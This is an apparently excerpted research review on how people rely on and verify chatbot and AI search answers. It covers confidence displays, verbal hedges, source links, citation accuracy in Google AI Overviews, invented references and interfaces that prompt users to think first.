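- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The researchers varied the displayed confidence level independently of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. Both effects are small, but it is worrying that the confidence level affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Percentages, which most interviewees had preferred, received the lowest trust ratings. People trusted the medical answers less than the others whichever indicator they saw.

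The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked again about trust and overall impressions. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. This is unsurprising, because someone who knows an answer is wrong doesn't need an estimate of its accuracy. Chatbot users usually have to decide whether to trust an answer before anyone tells them if it is right, so the small differences in the first ratings matter more. After the reveal, people who had seen a high-confidence indicator lost more trust on average than those who had seen a low-confidence one.

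The experiment measured only perceptions. Participants saw a static picture and had no decision to make, so their ratings don't show whether they would have looked anything up.

### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words, and the exact phrase strongly affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 52% is far too large for that.

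*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether personal and impersonal expressions of doubt affect people differently. Its 404 participants answered eight medical questions, and most saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another group, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

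| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (of 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges on all four measures, while the impersonal group did not differ significantly from it on any. This is weaker evidence for first-person wording than it seems, because the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the AI. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5%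 to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop.

First-person hedges may have made people warier of the unhedged answers too. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the impersonal group. The group that never saw hedges also answered correctly 33% of the time when the AI was wrong. Such an effect would be the opposite of the implied truth effect, but the result comes from an exploratory analysis.

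The evidence on checking is mostly self-reported. People said they had searched the web for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. The researchers also logged clicks on the AI's links, which did not rise significantly when the answer was hedged. Depending on the group, people said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers but had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

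A pilot study did find more checking when answers expressed uncertainty. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave people quiz answers with a button for viewing the source. They pressed it for 70% of the answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The study had only six participants, and they weren't allowed to search anywhere else.

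Whether a hedge improves decisions depends on how often the answers that carry it are wrong. In Kim's experiment, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If *w* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedge helps when

8.4 × *w* > 3.0 × (1 − *w*)

or when *w* is above about 26%. For the impersonal hedge, the same calculation gives about 43%. These thresholds are rough, but they show why hedging at random would be a bad idea for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. The same chatbot could usefully hedge on the few answers that it often gets wrong. Even then, a hedge wouldn't undo all the harm of a wrong answer. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who had never seen its answers were right 65% of the time.

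### When a display directs checking and when it replaces it

A display can lead people to look up the answers that are most likely to be wrong. It can also lead them to skip checking, if they treat the score as proof that someone has already checked. The diagram of reasoning steps seems to have had both effects.

Replacing some checks may be worthwhile, depending on how much a person checked before. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a display gives low scores to 20 answers, including seven of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 20 covers seven errors. If she used to check 20 answers at random, she covered two errors on average, so the display helps her cover five more. If she used to check 90 at random, she covered nine on average, so she now does 70 fewer checks but covers two fewer errors.

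Participants in Villavicencio's study had links and a search panel and used both often, so a confidence display could reduce their checking a good deal. Most chatbot users probably check less, so a display might help them more. However, enough of the wrong answers would need low scores, and current models give many of their errors high scores.

People also need to know what to do about a low score. One of Warren's interviewees suggested that the chatbot mark the doubtful parts of an answer and ask the user to fact-check them. In the experiment, the version with source icons and a sentence about confidence came closest to this. Its low-confidence wording for the plant question told people to double-check with a gardening resource. People rated this version highest for giving enough information to judge the answer, but nobody measured whether it would make them check.

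Errors with high scores are harder to catch. In the example above, three of the ten errors had high scores, and a user who follows the display will never check them. If a mistake would do serious harm, she should check the answer whatever the score.

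## Source links and citations

Many chatbots and AI search tools now supply links with their answers, so a user who wants to check an answer can save time by opening a page instead of searching for one. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worth doing only when the chance of error was above 12.5%. If a link cuts the check to one minute, it is worth doing when the chance of error is above about 4%.

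A link can also make an answer look already checked, even to a user who never opens the link. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link made it seem that the chatbot "actually went in and did research". A user who believes this will think an error is less likely and see less reason to check. Blanchard and colleagues credit links with making answers easier to verify, but warn that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Links probably have both effects. Whether they help on balance depends on how often people open them and whether the pages support the answers.

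### What people say and what they click

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified its answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. About four in five respondents said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

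"Some of the time" could describe someone who checks every medical answer or someone who once looked up a date. The respondents' other answers suggest many were closer to the second. They rated "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" at 3.41 on a five-point scale, but gave 3.12 to a statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false.

Records of clicks give much lower numbers. For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out editors and bots. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of views of articles that had any linked references. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. During the month, 93% of the links got no clicks. Because Wikipedia has so many readers, the total still came to more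 than 14 million clicks, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025).

Many of those clicks probably came from readers looking for more information rather than checking a claim. Readers clicked references more than twice as often in short articles as in otherwise similar long ones (0.68% against 0.27%), and they were especially drawn to references about births, deaths and marriages. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly open references when Wikipedia doesn't contain what they are looking for. Some readers may also have clicked because they trust short articles less, but the logs don't record why anyone clicked.

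Links in Google's AI summaries get little use either. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, and were more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same data further in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The differences in clicks on ordinary results and in stopping remained after they accounted for search wording and each person's habits.

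The 1% may be an undercount. The researchers checked only the first three links in each summary and only the next page a person visited. They also collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, when Google may have been citing different pages. Google called the study's methodology flawed, according to the trade publication PPC Land. But even if the true figure were three times as high, people would still have ignored the links in 97% of visits.

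A newer experiment shows that the summaries keep people from visiting other sites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned American desktop users to see Google as usual or with its AI Overviews hidden by a browser extension. On searches that triggered an overview, people made 0.38 clicks on unpaid links per search when they saw it and 0.61 when they didn't. PPC Land reports that in a revised version of the paper, 73% of searches with an overview ended without a visit to any other site, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. People were equally satisfied with and without the overviews.

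Fewer visits to source pages don't necessarily mean that people check less. Without the overview, people often had to open a page just to get an answer, and they may have believed the first one they opened, though they did at least see who had written it.

The 94.7% and 1% figures have different denominators, so the gap between them does not show that people lie about checking. The Wikipedia figures also have different denominators.

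| | What counts as one case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of chatbot users | A person | 94.7% verify some of the time |
| Wikipedia references | A view of an article with linked references | 0.29% include a click on one |
| Google's AI summaries | A visit to a results page with a summary | 1% lead to a click on a link in it |

Suppose 1,000 people each read 100 AI answers in a month and open one source in total. The click rate is 1%, but all 1,000 can truthfully say they verify some of the time. People can also verify without clicking the links. Someone who ran a second search to check a summary would appear in Pew's records as continuing to search Google. Many searches, such as one for a film's running time, don't need a check.

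So the survey and the logs can both be right. But the survey provides almost no information about the share of answers that people check, which matters more for catching errors than the share of people who ever check one. When researchers have compared people's reported use of sources with the same people's clicks, the reported use has been higher. In the experiment on hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", participants said they had used the linked sources for about twice as many answers as they had clicked links for.

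### An experiment with links, explanations and contradictions

Click records don't show whether the answers were right, so they can't show whether links led to better decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran two studies that could show this. In the first, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants thought aloud and could open ChatGPT's sources but not search the web themselves.

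ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. They then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 tasks, although their confidence rose in 19 of them. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had opened sources in seven of those cases. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had believed its answer found the mistake by checking the sources.

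An answer's explanation, contradictions in that explanation, and sources seemed to influence whether people relied on the answer. The second study tested these factors on 308 American adults, using a method and analysis plan the researchers had registered in advance. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with a paragraph of explanation, and half came with three links, in every combination. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere.

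| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Opened a link when the answer was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when the answer was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Confidence in own final answer when Theta's was wrong (of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

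Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers, so they reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. Links reduced both, though the drop in underreliance was not significant by itself. The effect of links did differ significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002). Few of the warnings and confidence displays that researchers have tested lowered both rates.

Links also made answers seem verified. When Theta was wrong, seeing links made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, though they opened a link less than a third of the time. Several wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Another 29 said they had rejected answers because there were none. The researchers had added the links at random, so a missing link did not indicate an error.

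In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, the source icons were only part of a picture, so nobody could open the links. People who saw the icons rated the answer's accuracy at 3.79 out of 5, the highest average of any group, but it did not differ significantly from the others. Unopened links may therefore add little credibility, at least to a single answer from an unfamiliar chatbot.

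In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one link for every answer that had any. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they had ignored the links. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links.

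More troubling, people who had opened a link still accepted Theta's wrong answer 63% of the time. They spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, twice as long as participants who didn't open one. The links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. But a page on the right subject may not contain the deciding fact, or the reader may not find it, so opening a source doesn't ensure that the answer gets checked.

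Contradictions were an easier way to spot errors, since people could find them without leaving the answer. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which the researchers hadn't planned. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones, though three questions are too few to generalize from.

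The experiment made links without explanations look better than they would in many real products. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and Theta was wrong far more often than current chatbots are. With half of the answers wrong, people made the right decision 53% of the time with links alone, 52% with links and explanations, 48% with explanations alone and 45% with neither. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a tool that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69%, 74%, 72% and 63%, in the same order. Links with explanations would do better than links alone once the tool was right more than about 57% of the time. People would presumably treat a better tool differently, so the exact percentages mean little, but a designer who copied the layout that did best in the experiment might choose the wrong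 one for a more accurate tool.

### How often AI citations hold up

Theta's links were all real, which early AI search tools could not guarantee. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight such tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The testers took passages from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool to name the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Some invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

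Those tools are now well out of date, and links to pages that don't exist are less of a problem when a tool retrieves the pages before it writes. The more common failure today is probably a link to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) measured how often this happens. In March and April 2026 the researchers ran 55,393 popular searches, collected 7,583 AI Overviews, and used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

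| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Nothing about it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |
| A contradiction of it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

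An average overview contained about 13 claims, of which 1.4 lacked proper support. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, Coachella tickets could be on sale at a site that none of the cited pages mentioned. The researchers couldn't read cited social media posts or the hidden parts of paywalled articles, so they may have missed support for some claims. But they counted a claim as supported if any cited page backed it up, so a reader who opened only one page would find support less often.

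A respected publisher's name or logo does little to help users find unsupported claims, because the mistake is usually in the summary. The websites that Google cited were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

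How often a chatbot cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six chatbots, but was right 93.7% of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Across all six chatbots, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not significant, though six is too few to rule out a real relationship. The researchers had told the chatbots to cite their sources, so these rates don't show how often they would cite sources unprompted.

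A literature search can return only real citations and still produce a bad list. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) compared lists from four AI tools with one that a librarian had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, three large indexes of academic work. The audit covered 16 runs, with up to 20 references in each. Kudelka checked whether each reference's DOI, a permanent identifier that most academic articles have, existed and led to the right work.

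Requests in ordinary language often produced too few references, recurring citation errors, and little overlap with the librarian's list. Structured queries with operators such as AND and OR produced more complete lists and more references that Kudelka could trace, but repeating the same search gave different results. A student who verified every reference on such a list would know that the works existed, but not which others the tool had left out or whether a second search would have found them. Similarly, the STAIRS lawyers retrieved documents that were nearly all relevant, but could not tell which relevant ones they had missed.

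### Requests for works that don't exist

A student who can't find an article from a chatbot's list may ask a librarian, who then has to work out whether the article is hard to find or was never written. In *AI, libraries, and literacy*, an editorial in the journal of American medical librarians, Carroll, Boruff and Kraft (2026) name invented citations among the problems that AI creates for researchers. They argue that health librarians are well placed to lead the response because they already approach information systems with discernment.

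Counts of requests for invented works are scarce, so it is hard to say how much of librarians' time they take. They may take a disproportionate share, because a librarian looking for an article that doesn't exist has no clear point at which to stop. As a made-up example, suppose a library gets 90 requests for real works, which take three minutes each, and ten for invented works, which take 20 minutes each. The invented works are a tenth of the requests but take up 200 of the 470 minutes, or 43% of the time.

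An empty search doesn't prove that a cited article doesn't exist, because the database may not cover the journal or year. The journal itself provides better evidence. If the reference gives a volume and page numbers, a librarian can check the volume's table of contents to see what is on those pages. If it is a different article, the reference is wrong as written, though a real article with similar details may exist elsewhere.

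### Checking one citation

A reader can check a citation by asking whether the work exists, whether the source they found is the one named, and whether it supports the claim. For example, a chatbot might cite "Piccardi et al. (2020), Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia" for the claim that only 0.29% of Wikipedia readers ever open a source.

**Does the work exist?** The reader searches for the title in quotation marks outside the chatbot, or looks up the DOI if there is one. This takes a few seconds, and the paper turns up in the proceedings of a 2020 conference. Many invented references fail this check, including two of the three in the essay Gemini wrote for Laflen about abolishing stairs.

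**Is it the work named?** She compares the title, authors, year and publisher with those in the citation, and here they match. In other cases, a real DOI may lead to an unrelated paper, or a link may lead to a copy of an article on another website, as some did in the Tow Center's test. The version can also matter. In their April draft, Agarwal and Sen report that AI Overviews cut clicks by 38%, but the figure in their June revision is 39.8%, according to PPC Land. Someone who opened the wrong version might mistake a correct figure for an error.

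**Does it say this?** She searches the paper for "0.29" and finds that it is a share of page views, not of readers. A person who looks at many pages has many chances to click. If the chance is 0.29% on every page, the probability that someone who views 100 pages clicks on at least one reference is

1 − 0.9971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25

or about 25%. The chatbot's claim is badly wrong, even though the paper is real, the details are correct and the number appears in it.

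The third question takes the longest to answer and is the easiest to skip, because a real paper with the right title feels like confirmation. It is also the most necessary question to ask of today's AI search tools, judging by the 11% of claims in Google's overviews that lacked proper support.

A citation that passes all three tests shows only that the chatbot reported the source accurately. The source itself may be wrong or promote someone's interests. Someone who followed a correct citation to minimumwage.com would still need lateral reading to learn that a public relations firm was behind it.

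### Excerpts in place of bare links

Much of the work in the third step is finding the right passage. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight pages. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews with questions about mental health and found a median of 10 to 12 citations per answer in English. Across all languages, 7.3% of the answers had no citations. Suppose a reader wants to check one sentence against ten pages, only one of which contains the fact, and each page takes a minute to search. If she opens them in random order, she will need five and a half minutes on average, so she would be better off ignoring the links and running her own search.

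A tool could make sources quicker to check by putting the relevant passage next to the claim. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred designs with excerpts and wanted to open them without leaving the conversation. One said she probably wouldn't check a link if she was in a rush, because she would have to do the extra work herself. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people judged whether claims were true or false. Building the evidence into the page, for example with drop-down buttons, improved how people engaged with the sources.

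Wikipedia offers a weaker sort of preview. When a reader on a computer holds the mouse over a footnote number, a small box shows details of the reference, usually a title and publisher rather than the cited passage. Piccardi and colleagues found that readers did this for more than a second in 1.4% of page views, two and a half times the rate at which computer users clicked through to a source. Some of these hovers may have been accidental, but people seem readier to look at a source when they don't have to leave the page.

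This is modest evidence for excerpts. Interviewees' preferences don't show what they would do, and people can engage with an excerpt without catching an error. An excerpt may also make an answer look even more thoroughly checked than a link does, although the same tool usually chooses both the claim and the passage meant to support it.

The error about Artemis II shows how an excerpt could mislead. The overview stated that the mission orbits the Moon. A cited page explained that the spacecraft would not enter lunar orbit and that "the plan is to loop around it". An excerpt with only those last words would seem to confirm the mistake, even though the sentence before them corrects it. An excerpt should therefore include the surrounding sentences and link to that point on the page, so that readers can see what the tool left out.

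## Interfaces that make users do part of the thinking

Links and excerpts help users check an answer after it appears. An interface can also involve users earlier, as librarians did long before computers. In a reference interview, a librarian asks what a person needs before suggesting sources, because people often ask for something other than what they want to know. Someone who asks where the medical books are may want to know whether two drugs are safe to take together. The librarian might ask what she is trying to learn, what she has already read and how she will use the information, then check at the end that the answer was complete.

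In the 1980s, researchers tested Maryland's public libraries by having people pose as patrons and ask questions with known answers. Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward reported in 1985 that staff answered only about 55% of the questions completely and correctly. Staff did better when they asked clarifying questions and checked afterward that they had answered the request. This is a correlation, and good librarians may do many other things well, but it makes sense that librarians are more likely to answer a question correctly if they have understood it.

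A reference interview mainly helps the librarian, but it may also help the patron judge the answer, since she has had to say what a good answer would contain. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment on this with a chatbot that asks clarifying questions before it answers. Each participant received three answers, two of which broke one of the user's requirements. The paper distinguishes clarifying questions from ones that prompt people to reason about an answer they already have. Earlier research found that questions of the second kind can help people spot flawed claims.

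### Nudges and boosts

Behavioral scientists distinguish two ways to help people make better decisions. A nudge is a change in the setting that steers behavior, such as moving more reliable pages up a list of search results. A boost is a skill, such as lateral reading, that people keep when the tool is gone. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, note that boosts are often considered more ethical because they leave people free to choose and make people more competent.

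A nudge only has to work while it is on the screen, but to find out whether an interface works as a boost, researchers have to remove it and see how people manage without it. Classroom workshops are also meant as boosts, but an interface could teach people while they look for something they want to know.

### Cognitive forcing

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to stop themselves from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good.

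The data came from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

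Two simple designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs made people do something first:

- answer alone, then see the advice and decide whether to change the answer
- wait 30 seconds for the advice
- click a button to ask for the advice

Some participants worked without AI. Each person used two designs from a larger set and answered 12 scored questions with each. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove and how they rated the designs.

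| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the system complex (of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trusted the AI (of 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would use the system frequently (of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

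Accuracy across all questions was almost the same with forcing and simple designs. Since people with forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done a little worse when it was right. Working backward from the averages, they chose correctly about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the simple designs. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points on wrong advice and lost about five on right advice. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing improves accuracy when

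19 × *w* > 5 × (1 − *w*)

or when *w* is above about 21%. The five-point loss may be partly due to chance, so this threshold is rough. But it suggests that forcing people to think about every answer would do more harm than good with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much people enjoy mental effort. Among people in the top half, forcing cut the share of wrong advice they followed from 77% to 57%. In the bottom half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. But when the AI was wrong, correct choices of the ingredient to remove rose significantly in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the top half and from 9% to 26% in the bottom half, which makes the gap less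 clear. The top half pulled ahead only when the score also required choosing the best replacement.

The ratings are also less clear-cut than the claim in the paper's summary that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also trusted the system less and wanted to use it less, but these differences were not significant. The exception was people with a high need for cognition, who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less, although they gained the most from them. Across all designs, people who trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong.

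### Forcing and language models

People using a language model often have to judge a long draft instead of a single suggestion. Some AI tools first show a plan of their steps, which the user can check for mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step.

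Before giving feedback on the plan and draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so this comparison doesn't show that either exercise was better than no exercise.

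A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to have its results reversed. Contrary to the raw results, it shows the assumptions group giving less accurate feedback than the control group, and people judging faulty plans more accurately than sound ones. The most likely explanation is that someone coded accuracy backward. If so, the assumptions questions did help compared with no questions (p = 0.002), but the paper needs a correction before anyone relies on that result. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as most helpful, although it had no measurable benefit.

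Another form of forcing gives people only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People overrelied on the AI less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full explanations. This seems to conflict with the experiment on the fictional AI Theta, where explanations made people accept more wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research that may explain the difference. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Reading a paragraph from the same AI doesn't let people check a claim about Olympic history the way they can check a path by following it.

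Interfaces that force users to think can also fail. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

Gentler designs prompt users to reflect without making them wait or answer first. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), 40 university students searched with an AI tool, and prompts to pause and consider other views led them to explore more topics and ask more follow-up questions. *MetaCues* (2026) automates such prompts and compares the tool with and without them in a study of 146 people, measuring search behavior and how confident people are in their opinions. These measures are useful,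 but someone can ask many follow-up questions and still believe a false answer.

### A chatbot that coaches instead of answering

The coaching chatbot mentioned earlier was meant to provide a boost during an ordinary search. Bink and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 261 people to one of three interfaces. The first was a plain page of search results. The second added an AI overview, which the researchers had set to give the wrong answer to the medical question participants were working on. The third had the same misleading overview plus a "Digital Literacy Copilot", a chatbot that taught lateral reading and SIFT but refused to answer the question. The copilot had no access to people's searches or clicks, so they had to tell it what they had searched for or clicked on.

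Each participant researched whether one treatment works: antioxidants for female infertility, melatonin for jet lag, or traction for lower back pain. According to Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, only melatonin works.

| | Search results | With AI overview | With overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
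| Average number of searches | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Confidence in the answer (of 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The researchers predicted that the copilot would make people more accurate and more confident, and that they would open more pages and run more searches. None of these predictions came true. The misleading overview clearly lowered accuracy. Bink and colleagues suggest that the copilot may have undone some of the damage, because its users did not do significantly worse than people with plain search results. But that comparison only just missed significance (p = 0.043, against a threshold of 0.0125). It is fairer to compare the two groups that saw the misleading overview. The copilot group did nine percentage points better, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24 in a simple test).

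The copilot recommended leaving the page to check it, but it may have failed because talking to it took the place of that checking. People spent an average of about three minutes talking to it, and 92% of them did so before they searched. They then opened search results only half as often as people who had just the results, perhaps because they had run out of patience. Across all three groups, 62% of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. People chose whether to open a result, so the pages may not explain the whole gap.

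The search results also made the task harder. About twice as many page descriptions gave only a "yes" to the medical question as gave only a "no", and people hardly ever clicked first on a "no". On the melatonin question, where the right answer was yes, 89% answered correctly, compared with only 33% on the traction question.

Some participants liked being questioned, and one said the copilot "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others wanted an answer, and one told it, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Each participant had a single session and answered the medical question right after searching, so the experiment shows that the copilot helped people little while they used it, but not whether they kept any skill afterward.

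### Ten days after the help ends

Two other studies did test people without the tool. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) gave people different amounts of help in checking political, health and other claims. One group used Althea, an AI fact-checking system, to explore a claim step by step. They could look up the source's record, find earlier fact-checks, or read the arguments on each side, and Althea prompted them for their own judgment along the way. A second group received Althea's verdict with its evidence. A third checked the claim on their own with any websites or tools they liked, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, those who returned judged claims without Althea.

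| | Right after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Given Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Searched on their own | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal while people were using them. Ten days later, these participants were still eight or nine points ahead of the news group on the claims they had worked on, but they did no better than that group on new claims. Guiding people through the evidence left them with no more skill than giving them a verdict. This may be partly because the guided version didn't withhold the answer. It could retrieve professional fact-checks, which contain verdicts, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it also gave a verdict of its own. One passage says it gave none, and another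 says it gave one after the evidence.

Churina and colleagues also report that guided participants kept up their checking habits. But they measured persistence as the size of the change since the first session, whether up or down, so a large value could mean that people had dropped the habits.

The people who searched on their own did much better on new claims. This would be the strongest evidence in this section for making users do the work, but the researchers recruited this group later than the others instead of assigning people to it at random. Also, only 45.8% of the group returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, so perhaps only the most capable or conscientious came back.

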